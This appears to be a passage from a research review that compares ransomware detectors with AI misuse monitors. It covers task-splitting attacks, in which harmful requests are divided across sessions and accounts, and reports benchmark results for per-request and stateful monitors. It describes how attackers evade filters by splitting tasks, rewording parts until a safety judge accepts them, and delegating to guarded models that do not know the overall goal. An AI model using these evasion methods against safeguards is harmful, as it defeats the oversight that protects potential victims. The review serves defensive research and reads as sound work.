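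ShieldFS also has system-wide statistics, but van Sloun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it missed ANIMAGUS. ShieldFS's system-wide classifier may never have run, as happened in *The Naked Sun*.

### What the monitoring costs

Detectors that cover every process have to record what every process does, which slows file operations. Van Sloun and colleagues timed individual file operations on Windows and Linux computers with different amounts of monitoring. The most detailed monitoring increased the time an operation took by up to 350% and reduced the speed of a solid-state drive from about 530 to 130 megabytes per second. Calculating entropy caused the most delay. For the harmless programs in the ShieldFS recordings, full monitoring would have added 181% to the time spent on file operations, compared with 35% without entropy. Earlier studies had often tested their detectors on mechanical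 hard disks, which are so slow that the extra delay hardly shows, or had not measured disk performance.

Hitaj and colleagues report an average slowdown of only 6.76% for Minerva, which does calculate entropy. This result is hard to compare with that of van Sloun and colleagues, who used physical computers because they thought a virtual machine would distort the timings. Hitaj and colleagues ran their test in a virtual machine, with operations of up to 100 megabytes. Minerva also does less work because it ignores system and program files.

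To reduce the overhead, van Sloun and colleagues built a detector with five levels of monitoring. It moves a process up a level when the process looks suspicious and down when it looks harmless. The average overhead for harmless programs fell to between 6% and 19%, depending on the level at which processes started, and the detector still caught all 91 ransomware processes in the test set. But it went back to scoring one process at a time, and they say they did not design it to resist divided attacks. It saves time by monitoring harmless-looking processes less closely, and each process in a well-divided attack looks harmless.

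### Why a different unit of analysis helped

The argument about identical features still applies to these detectors, but a detector that scores files uses different features. A file under attack differs from one that someone is editing, so the classifier can learn that difference even if every process involved looks ordinary.

Detection recovered where the defender could observe an object that every part of the attack had to touch. For the malware of 2011, this was a browser setting. For Minerva and DEFEAT, it was the victim's documents, and for the machine-wide detectors, it was the file operations that all processes send through the same operating system. Attackers could change which process did the work and how quickly, but they couldn't avoid the shared object without giving up the attack. Retraining was the exception. It didn't need a shared object because when an attack is divided by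 kind of work, each part is unusual on its own.

Choosing which object to monitor requires knowing what the attacker wants. Minerva can be fast because ransomware must overwrite files. Malware that only copied files would leave their contents unchanged, so most of Minerva's features would be of little use against it.

The defender also needs an observation point that the attacker can neither avoid nor disable. Hitaj et al. and Ahmed et al. both assume that malware cannot tamper with the part of the operating system that records file operations. Zhao et al. expect future ransomware to spread its work over several computers on a network, in which case a detector on any one of them would miss most of the attack. They propose sending behaviour records from every computer to a central server, which is feasible for a company that administers all the computers.

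## What carries over from malware to AI services, and what does not

A detector that scores each part of an attack separately can miss the whole attack. Per-request filters also score requests separately, so AI services should have the same weakness that malware researchers found. The researchers' remedies may not work as well for AI services, because most of them relied on an operating system that could observe every process and file, and an AI provider sees much less.

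| On a computer | In an AI service | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| A process | A request, a conversation or an account | Well for requests, less well for accounts |
| The operating system | The AI provider | Partly, because the provider sees only what users send to its own models |
| Communication between processes | Pooling of the answers by the user | Poorly, because pooling happens outside the service |
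| The victim's files | Harm in the world | Poorly, unless the model itself carries out the harmful act |

### Requests resemble processes more than accounts do

The way of dividing ransomware's work that most resembles task splitting is to give each process a different kind of work, because each request in a split task also asks for a different component. This method also needed few processes, and the number of parts in AI experiments is similarly small. Harmful tasks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark consist of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and those that Sun and colleagues built need two to six pieces of code.

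A user can match ordinary behaviour more easily than malware can. De Gaspari and colleagues had to measure what ordinary programs do and then imitate the averages. A user who asks for a common software component doesn't have to imitate anyone, because the request is already ordinary.

An operating system can identify which process issued each operation, but an account on an AI service does not always correspond to one person. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers reach the same party. Judging a whole account can miss part of an attack if one person uses several accounts, and can combine innocent people's requests if several unrelated people share one.

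### What the provider cannot see

Cooperating processes can hide the data they exchange, but the exchange still takes place on the victim's computer. De Gaspari and colleagues acknowledged that a detector with deeper access to the operating system could intercept the exchange between their prototype's processes.

Pooling leaves no such trace, and the provider could not detect it even with full access to its own systems. Sun and colleagues prove that this holds even if the provider examines the model's internal activity, because that activity depends on the same requests whether or not somebody later combines the answers.

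The provider usually can't see the harm either, so it has no equivalent of the files that Minerva monitors. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do. The harm came when an employer hired one of them, which happened outside the AI service.

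The comparison works better when the model acts as an agent, using tools such as email or a command line to carry out a task. In one test case from Pramod and colleagues, an agent sends a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker. The transcript records the harmful acts, so a monitor can look for them much as Minerva looks for damage to files. But if the user splits the job among several agents, each transcript may again contain only a harmless-looking part.

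In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) propose using similarity between transcripts as a partial substitute for a shared object. The parts of an attack have a common objective, so their texts may resemble one another even when each looks harmless. The monitor converts each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to group transcripts from different accounts. Similarity is weaker evidence than a shared file, because two people who ask similar questions may be unrelated, while two processes that write to the same document are certainly affecting the same victim.

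### The evader is a user, not the model

Every process in the malware experiments ran the attacker's code. In task splitting, the model can answer each question honestly with no information about the plan that connects them, so training it to be more honest or checking it for hidden intentions would not solve the problem.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output. In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a strong model, wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, then added the flaw. The combination succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%. GPT-4 judged the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference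 is large.

This experiment also shows a limit of monitoring a user's history. Claude received only an ordinary programming request, and the harmful step happened on a model that Claude's provider did not control. Even the user's full history with Claude would have contained nothing suspicious.

Users can also take a refused request to another provider. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the models it tested refused anywhere from under 10% to almost all of the dangerous biology questions. Every open-weight model tested, meaning one that anyone can download and run, refused fewer than half. If a provider blocks the last part of a split task, the user may therefore just get it elsewhere, and the provider can't take back the parts it has already supplied. ShieldFS, by contrast, could restore files after it detected an attack.

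If an unguarded model can do the whole task, splitting it hardly matters. The danger lies in tasks that only a guarded model is capable of helping with. Brown and colleagues' 2025 paper measures this danger as misuse uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly. In the experiment with flawed programs, the uplift for Llama 2 70B was about 41 percentage points. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones, so uplift on any given task may not last long.

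A user can also work more slowly than ransomware can. Malware that works slowly gives the victim longer to notice it, but someone collecting components can wait days between requests. A stateful monitor can connect those requests only if it keeps the early ones for as long as the project lasts. Even the 30-day retention that Forrester reported for Anthropic's most capable models could be too short for a project that takes months.

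### Advantages that malware defenders did not have

Requests to an AI service are written in readable language and often indicate what the user wants the answer for, whereas ShieldFS had to infer a program's purpose from counts of file operations. Users can lie about their purpose, but a reviewer or a second language model can still read several requests together and check whether they make sense as one project.

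The provider also has its records in one place because its servers receive all users' requests to its models, so it doesn't need to build the central server that Zhao and colleagues proposed. However, privacy rules or contracts may limit how long it can keep those records.

A program can easily start thousands of processes, but a new account may require another payment method or identity check. Brown and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that switching between accounts may itself produce unusual patterns. These obstacles should discourage large-scale misuse more than a single task split into four parts, which needs at most four accounts.

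Having to plan the split and combine the answers may be a bigger obstacle for the user. Dividing ransomware's work barely reduced its performance, but splitting a question can make the answer worse. Brown and colleagues found that breaking questions into smaller ones lowered accuracy when a strong model was willing to answer the originals directly. Sun and colleagues used an unguarded local model to plan 491 harmful programming tasks and assemble the code, with each part requested once from a stronger service. Only 262 tasks produced a working result. In the rest, either the code for some part or the assembled program did not work.

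Jones and colleagues' results depended heavily on the attacker's side of the work. Each row below pairs a different weak model with Claude 3 Opus in the experiment with flawed programs.

| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% | 41 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25 points |

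Llama 2 13B could do little with the strong model's program. Mistral 7B did best overall but gained less than Llama 2 70B, because it could already do a quarter of the tasks alone. Splitting most helps someone who can't do the task alone but can use the answers.

Better open models are making it easier to plan how to split a harmful task. In the 2026 experiments by Brown and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the difficult hacking exercises in a standard agent set-up. It solved 37% to 40% when it planned the work and delegated parts to GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the overall goal. A person who can't plan a split may soon be able to leave the planning to a model on their own computer.

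These advantages don't remove the problem of benign requests that match harmful ones. A provider can tell from readable text what a component is, but not necessarily who will misuse it. Logs and account checks help only if they add information about the person or the other parts of the task.

### What triggers a closer look

Many AI safeguards use a first stage that needs little compute to decide what gets a more compute-intensive check. This resembles the design that left ShieldFS's system-wide classifier unused. That classifier would have covered the whole machine if it had run, but the second stage in Anthropic's system is more limited. It is more accurate than the first stage but receives only the same exchange, so it has no access to a user's other conversations even when it runs.

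In an intermediate version of that system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. This is a sensible way to catch attacks that resemble known ones, but the first stage may still miss an ordinary-looking part of a split task.

A trigger can also depend on the subject. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's monitoring first flags conversations related to biology, then analyses whether the responses are dangerous. A harmless-looking biology question could therefore reach the second stage, but this helps detect a split task only if that stage can also consider related conversations.

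Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor can start a review when the current request gets a high suspicion score, or when the highest scores in a group of similar transcripts add up to a large enough total. Several moderately suspicious parts can therefore trigger a review together that none would trigger alone. But the classifier still scores one context at a time, and if every part scores close to zero, the total will too.

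### Five predictions

The comparison leads to five predictions about AI misuse filters. All of them assume a fixed false positive rate.

1. **Filters that score single requests or conversations lose much of their recall under modest splitting.** ShieldFS lost most of its recall with only ten processes. If AI filters kept most of their recall when users divided tasks into fewer than ten parts, the malware results would be a poor guide.

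2. **Improving the same per-request classifier recovers little.** As with retraining against ransomware divided by kind, it should help when the parts contain unusual content or wording, but not when ordinary users make the same requests.

3. **Judging a user's history together recovers much of the lost recall.** This should hold when most of the parts come through one account and reveal their purpose when read together. It should fail when the user does the incriminating part elsewhere, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

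4. **When the parts arrive through several accounts, recovery depends on linkage.** With reliable linkage, recall should approach that of a monitor that sees one user's whole history. Without it, recall should stay close to that of a per-request filter. Grouping requests by resemblance should give results in between, and should work less well as more ordinary users ask for similar help.

5. **A second stage that only per-request scores can trigger misses what the first stage misses.** Making the second stage more accurate should then add little. Random checks, or a trigger based on several requests together, should add more, provided that the second stage can see the related requests.

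## Experiments on AI models: a task split over one user's requests and sessions

Researchers can test the first three predictions where a service knows which requests come from the same user. They have studied that case since 2024, first measuring what the user gains by splitting a task and later what a filter can catch.

### A weak model with a strong helper

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a user can complete a harmful task by combining answers that are each acceptable. Jones and colleagues later showed for the first time, in an experiment with flawed programs, that a weak model and a safer, stronger one can together complete what neither would do alone. The experiment covered 300 combinations of a programming task and a security flaw. All three versions of Claude 3 nearly always refused to write flawed code, while most of the open models tried and usually failed.

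A control experiment rules out the explanation that splitting helped simply because small steps are easier. When each model handled every step itself, splitting raised Llama 2 70B's success rate only from 2.0% to 3.3% and lowered Mistral 7B's from 24.3% to 17.0%. The much higher rates of 43% and 50% depended on code from Claude 3 Opus. Even with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, as the helper, Llama 2 70B succeeded 39% of the time.

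Jones and colleagues also found large gains for hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images. But no filter monitored the requests, so the results show what a user can gain from splitting a task, not how easily a provider could detect it. The tasks may also have been too mild to need splitting, since Brown and colleagues report that newer models such as GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks in the Jones paper.

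### Questions that only a guarded model could answer

Brown and colleagues built their covert-misuse benchmark, first published in June 2025 and revised in April 2026, to avoid this problem. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused, and weak open models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. A smaller set of 15 covers cybersecurity.

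The table shows how often each method produced the right answer to the biology questions. The jailbreak column shows the result for the best of four jailbreak methods, and the last column shows the result for the better of two ways of splitting. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, planned the splits and combined the answers.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
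| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting clearly beat the best jailbreak only on o3 and GPT-5. The smaller differences on other models are weak evidence, because the test had only 50 questions. GPT-5's jump from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the benefit to the user, because refusals count as wrong answers, while guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored close to 25%, so GPT-5 added about 25 percentage points.

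Qwen2.5-7B's low score was partly due to how the questions were selected, because its mistakes helped decide which ones were kept. Larger open models gained less. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions directly and gained nothing from GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it had refused many of the direct questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals by retraining it. The uplift was also smaller in cybersecurity, where the guarded models refused fewer questions.

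All the guarded models in the table are more than a year old, and the benchmark used agreement between models instead of expert review to check the answers. It is better evidence that splitting a task can get around refusals than it is of how much real danger results.

### Whether a single request gives the task away

The guarded models often refused the parts too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of them and GPT-5 48%, so many of the parts did not look acceptable on their own. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals when it split 600 harmful aims from many subjects into five questions each. On average, the eight models tested refused 3% of the questions outright and another 7% in part. How acceptable the parts look evidently depends on the subject and on who writes the questions.

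Brown and colleagues tested whether a filter would do better by giving individual requests to Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. It had to distinguish requests derived from the harmful questions from similar requests derived from the original test, which guarded models almost always answer. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

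| Llama Guard 3 | Jailbreaks | Split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on a fifth of the data | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Split tasks were harder to detect than jailbreaks in both versions. This fits prediction 1, that filters scoring single requests lose much of their recall when tasks are split even modestly. The evidence is indirect because the split tasks were compared with jailbreaks, not with the same tasks left whole.

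Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, came closer to that comparison. They split two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device, into parts and gave the same parts to nine models in three ways. An attempt succeeded if the answers together supplied at least half the components on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

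The success rate roughly doubled, but the share of attempts that failed fell only from 81% to 63%, and some of those failures were ordinary mistakes rather than refusals. ShieldFS, by contrast, lost four-fifths of its recall when ten processes shared the work. Prediction 1 therefore seems to get the direction of the effect right but overstate its size, at least for the models' own refusals.

Prediction 2 was that improving the same per-request classifier recovers little, but training produced a larger gain, from 0.60 to 0.76. The prediction allowed for this when the parts contain unusual content, and the high refusal rates suggest that these parts did. The classifier was also trained on examples from the same source as the test, which is the most favourable case for a defender.

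### Reading the user's earlier requests together

A classifier that reads only a user's latest requests will miss earlier harmful ones if many harmless requests follow. Brown and colleagues instead kept a buffer of the 30 queries with the highest individual scores, out of as many as 400. A second classifier then read the buffer and judged the user. This raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the specially trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The history seems to help more when the model can work out how the requests fit together.

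The buffer would still produce too many false alarms for automatic blocking. At 90% recall, with one harmful query in a thousand, precision (the share of alarms that are real) was 0.3% for single queries and 13.9% for the buffer. Part of this improvement probably comes from counting users instead of queries, since a harmful user who sends more harmless queries is still one harmful user. In every mixture that Brown and colleagues report at this recall, more than 80% of the users flagged through the buffer were harmless. The "false positive rate" in their table is the share of alarms that are false, so the table does not show what share of all harmless users would be flagged.

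Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a record of the attack components each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model identifies which of these the assistant's answers supplied, and Magnet adds them to the user's record. It raises an alarm when the record contains a large enough share of the components for any listed attack. Harmless sessions and repeated requests add nothing to the record.

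Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. Magnet's precision in the table follows from the other scores they report.

| What the detector judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The user's accumulated components (Magnet) | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from using the history at all, and Magnet's form of memory added only three points. When the researchers repeated one attack session 25 times, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message detector's fell from 59% to 43% because copies of that session filled its memory.

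These results support prediction 3, that judging a user's history together recovers much of the lost recall, although the detectors were not compared at a fixed false positive rate. If half of the scenarios were harmful, Magnet would have wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.8% for the detector that judged sessions separately. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, a limit that Isak and Dressman compare to that of signature-based detection.

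In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested sequential monitors, which judge the whole conversation again each time a new request arrives. They used DecomposedHarm, their human-checked collection of harmful agent tasks split into parts. Pramod and colleagues later reran the monitors on conversations built from the same collection, with a language model playing the agent and its tools. At a false positive rate of up to 10%, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks. One that read everything up to that point caught 96%, and the simplest of Chen and colleagues' monitors caught 94%.

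This further supports prediction 3, but 78% is high for a monitor with no memory. The agent in these conversations carries out the harmful acts itself, which leaves more evidence than a user who only collects information. The 10% limit is also generous, at ten times the share of matched benign requests that Sun and colleagues allow a usable defence to block.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. It did in only 14% of harmful tasks for Chen and colleagues' simplest monitor, and in 50% for the best monitor. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm is useful against a real attacker, but a filter that reacts to preparation will also stop people preparing something legitimate.

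The monitors also wrongly flagged refusals. In one test, the agent declined the harmful request at the first harmful step. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most of the models tested. They seem to have reacted partly to how harmful the conversation sounded.

### When more history does not help

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found cases in which reading the whole conversation was no better than reading one message, as it had been in those tests. The paper's benchmark, CSTM-Bench, covers attacks on AI agents that work for a company under a written policy. Many of the attackers try to manipulate the agent or steal data through it, rather than collect parts of a forbidden answer. The benchmark also separates easy harmless traffic from hard harmless traffic, which resembles an attack in some ways.

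All three detectors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and differed mainly in the input they gave it. Azarafrooz tested the detectors on 26 attacks, then had another model reword the sessions that looked harmful on their own and tested the detectors again. The harmless scenarios stayed the same.

| What the detector judged | Attacks caught before rewording | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms, easy traffic | False alarms, hard traffic |
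|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in one log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Before the rewording, every attack contained at least one session that revealed it, so no detector needed the history. The rewording removed that evidence from 12 attacks. The detector that read the full log caught five of those 12, but it missed six other attacks that the session-by-session detector still caught. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages carry less weight among many that look like authorised work. Lack of space does not explain them, since no log filled more than 15% of what the model could read at once.

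Selecting the 50 messages that stood out most reduced the problem. Brown and colleagues' buffer works on a similar principle, so prediction 3 probably needs a condition: the history helps if something picks out the relevant parts. The samples are too small to settle the matter, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 54% to 86% for 19 of 26 and 32% to 68% for 13 of 26. Azarafrooz warns that such differences indicate only a direction. Another limitation is that models from one company did both the rewording and the judging.

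### High scores where misuse is common

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest detection scores. Its tasks are based on 24 reported cyber campaigns, and investigators had directly observed the attackers using language models in 13 of them. The researchers split each campaign into 4 to 16 parts. Whenever a safety judge that saw one request at a time rejected a part, a language model reworded it and tried again. The researchers then ran the accepted parts in an isolated test environment and kept only the sets that achieved the campaign's goal. This is a stronger check of harm than a language model's opinion of the answers.

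Mehta and colleagues report that the single-request judge is near chance on the finished data "by construction", because they had removed or reworded whatever it could detect. Its failure is therefore not evidence for prediction 1.

Before the rewording, the judge accepted about 60% of the parts, and a campaign had between ten and eleven parts on average. If its verdicts were independent, it would have accepted every part of a campaign about 0.5% of the time. The verdicts were probably not independent, so the true share may be higher. Still, splitting alone would often have failed against this judge, and most of the evasion came from rewording the parts to suit it.

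For the user-level detectors, the researchers represented the agent's actions as a graph. It linked actions that belonged to the same session, involved the same file or address, or contained similar text. Seven classifiers then labelled each action as malicious or harmless, with F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. But precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common misuse is in the test. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.95 if half the cases are harmful. If one case in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% of the same detector's alarms are real and its F1 is about 0.04. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and report recall at a fixed false positive rate.

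The same effect appears within FragBench. The best classifier scored 0.956 on all the campaigns together. When Mehta and colleagues tested it on one campaign at a time against all the harmless actions, F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, while accuracy stayed at about 95%. In the campaign with the lowest score, nearly all the test actions were harmless, so 95% accuracy means the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of them. The other six classifiers wrongly flagged between 7% and 16%. A service with millions of users could not act on so many false alarms.

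The harmless data may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. The malicious records came from tools that really ran, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless ones, including the tools' output, so a classifier could score well partly by telling real records from invented ones. In an early version, the two kinds were almost trivial to tell apart because each harmless record had only one session. The researchers then matched the lengths and several other properties, but they acknowledge that differences they did not measure may remain.

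Three of the seven classifiers were standard types not designed for graphs, but they scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Much of the signal may therefore be in individual actions rather than in the links between sessions. FragBench shows that detectors can recognise these campaigns after a single-request judge has accepted every part. It gives weaker support to prediction 3, because its main results do not compare the same detector with and without the user's history.

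### Harmless traffic that resembles an attack

Liao and colleagues tested more directly how much the choice of harmless traffic matters. Their system searches a bank of past queries for those that seem to serve the same purpose as the current one, and a language model then judges the group. On Chen and colleagues' data, increasing the number of retrieved queries from one to five raised the recall of Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 77% and lowered its precision from 93% to 91%. This is some of the clearest evidence for prediction 3, since recall rose far more than precision fell.

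A larger judge did not help in the same way. With five retrieved queries, Qwen3 8B had a recall of 74% and Qwen3 14B only 59%, although the larger model was more precise. Even when the researchers gave the judges five queries known to belong to the same task, recall was between 62% and 78%, depending on the model.

Liao and colleagues tested the search under more realistic conditions by hiding the parts of split tasks among 50,000 real ChatGPT queries. Their best search method still returned a part of the same task as its first result 96% of the time. The figure fell to 77% when they then added, for each query, five others that looked similar but had a different aim. Adding unrelated tasks as well made almost no further difference.

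The searches were less accurate for harmful tasks than the average suggests. With all the added queries in place, the first result was correct for only 51% to 62% of the queries from harmful tasks, depending on the search method, compared with 88% to 96% of those from harmless tasks. A search that returns the wrong neighbours can miss an attack or make an innocent person's request look like part of one.

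Easy harmless traffic therefore makes the defence look better than it is. A split task is easy to spot in ordinary chat, because most of that chat is about something else, and much harder to spot among requests from people who work on similar problems. Some of the harmless scenarios in the Magnet test came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The rest were failed attack attempts, which should be harder to tell from successful attacks. In CSTM-Bench, changing from easy to hard traffic raised the full-log detector's false alarms from none to half of the scenarios.

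Synthetic tasks can also make the defence look better than it is. The attackers in these tests mostly did not adapt to the detector, apart from the rewording in CSTM-Bench and FragBench. Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score on their benchmark is not evidence that a monitor would withstand someone trying to evade it. However, real accounts have payment records and patterns of use that the synthetic conversations lack, and a provider could use these as well.

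None of these studies included matched benign requests, so the hardest part of prediction 2, that no per-request classifier can tell such requests from an attacker's, is still untested in the one-user case. Sun and colleagues did include such requests. They also point out that history-based monitors have done well when they could see all the requests whose answers the attacker combined, which they can't do once the attacker spreads the attack over several accounts.

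## Experiments on AI models: a task split over many accounts

When the parts of a harmful task arrive through different accounts, no single user's history contains the plan. In a 2026 paper on distributed attacks, Brown and colleagues measured how often a monitor misses such a task and built a defence that compares requests from all users. Their work was motivated partly by an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

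### How much a standard monitor misses

Brown and colleagues built an attack in which the attacker's planning model delegates the parts of a hacking exercise to agents that run on a guarded model. The exercises came from Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition problems in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text. The standard monitor, a language model that reads one agent's transcript at a time, caught nearly every attack contained in one transcript but only about 20% of those spread over several.

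This result is the clearest support so far for prediction 1, that filters scoring single requests or conversations lose much of their recall when a task is split even modestly. ShieldFS's recall fell by about as much when ten processes shared the ransomware's work. Splitting may not explain the whole drop in this experiment, though, because the planner could also present each part as ordinary engineering work.

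The 20% figure also depends on the monitor's threshold and on what counts as a catch. In larger tests with simulated traffic, the standard monitor caught 55% to 75% of attack campaigns while refusing 1.5% to 2.7% of harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so an attack with many parts gave the monitor many chances to catch it. A monitor with an independent 8% chance of flagging each of ten parts would flag at least one 57% of the time. Prediction 1 therefore holds for single transcripts, but splitting reduces detection less than the 20% figure suggests if the provider acts on an alarm from any part.

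The attack helped only when the attacker's own model was weak. The table gives the share of ten hard exercises solved.

| Planning model | Alone | Directing GPT-5.2 agents, parts disguised | Directing GPT-5.2 agents, no disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 90% | 100% |

GLM-5 is an open-weight model too, so anyone able to run it would gain at most one more solved exercise out of ten by using the guarded model. Adding agents did not keep helping the weaker planner either, and in one configuration its success rate fell to 20%. When gpt-oss-120b instead worked with GPT-5.2 in a single conversation, it solved up to 64% of a set of 12 exercises. The two sets differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that hiding from the monitor made the attacker less successful.

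### Grouping requests from different users

The defence is a stateful monitor that works while requests are coming in. It processes each one as follows.

1. A classifier reads the request in its own transcript and scores how suspicious it looks.
2. The monitor compares the request's embedding with the average embedding of each existing group and assigns the request to the groups it most resembles, whichever account sent it.
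3. Each group keeps its most suspicious transcripts, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
4. If the new request scores high enough alone, or the group has accumulated enough suspicion, the monitor sends the case to a second language model.
5. That model reads a summary of the group and excerpts from its most suspicious transcripts, each labelled with its score and session. It then allows or denies the new request.

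Suppose a single transcript triggers a review if it scores at least 0.9, and a group of transcripts triggers one if their scores total at least 2. Five transcripts that score 0.4 each would then trigger a review together, although none would alone.

The second model's instructions tell the model to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. They also tell it not to deny a request just for mentioning vulnerabilities or hacking competitions. Even so, they describe the policy as conservative and warn that it can block legitimate defensive work.

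### Detection rates, speed and delay

Brown and colleagues replayed the attacks within simulated datacenter traffic, at two ratios of harmless to attack conversations.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
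| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | about 85% | 9.01% |

At the same false positive rate, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred than the standard monitor. When both caught 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

The stateful monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. At the higher traffic level, the 99th percentile of the delay before detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure probably exaggerates the gain in speed, because it counts a missed campaign as a delay equal to the campaign's full length. Both monitors missed well over 1% of campaigns, so the slowest 1% are probably mostly misses. Catching more campaigns would improve the figure even if the monitor detected them no faster.

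The method added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, because the second model runs only on the few cases that reach it. The computation needed to find the right group and the memory required both grow in proportion to the number of groups, but neither should prevent a large provider from using the method.

### Why more traffic makes the problem harder

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks but persists as harmless traffic grows very large. In the table, the monitor needed a higher false positive rate to catch about 85% of campaigns when there was more harmless traffic. The table doesn't clearly show the advantage shrinking, because the false positive rates differ between the two traffic levels.

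A monitor that adds up suspicion across a group can raise more false alarms as the group grows, whereas a per-request filter with a fixed threshold has the same recall and false positive rate however many people use the service. In the example with a group threshold of 2, suppose that one harmless request in a hundred scores 0.4. A group of 100 harmless requests would contain about one of these, but a group of 1,000 would contain about ten, enough to trigger a review without any attacker. The operator can raise the threshold or make the groups narrower, but a higher threshold requires more evidence to catch each attack, and narrower groups are more likely to split an attack's requests between them.

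The second model can still clear a group that contains only harmless requests. But as a group grows, more harmless transcripts could take the place of the attacker's among the excerpts that the model reads.

Even 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation is a very favourable ratio for a defender. On a real service, the ratio could be thousands or millions to one. The two levels Brown and colleagues tested don't show whether any advantage would remain at such high ratios.

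### A 1.47% false positive rate in a large service

On a service with 300 million users who each have one conversation a day, a monitor that checked every conversation and wrongly refused 1.47% would interrupt 4.4 million harmless conversations daily. If the errors were random, about 36% of users would experience at least one in a month.

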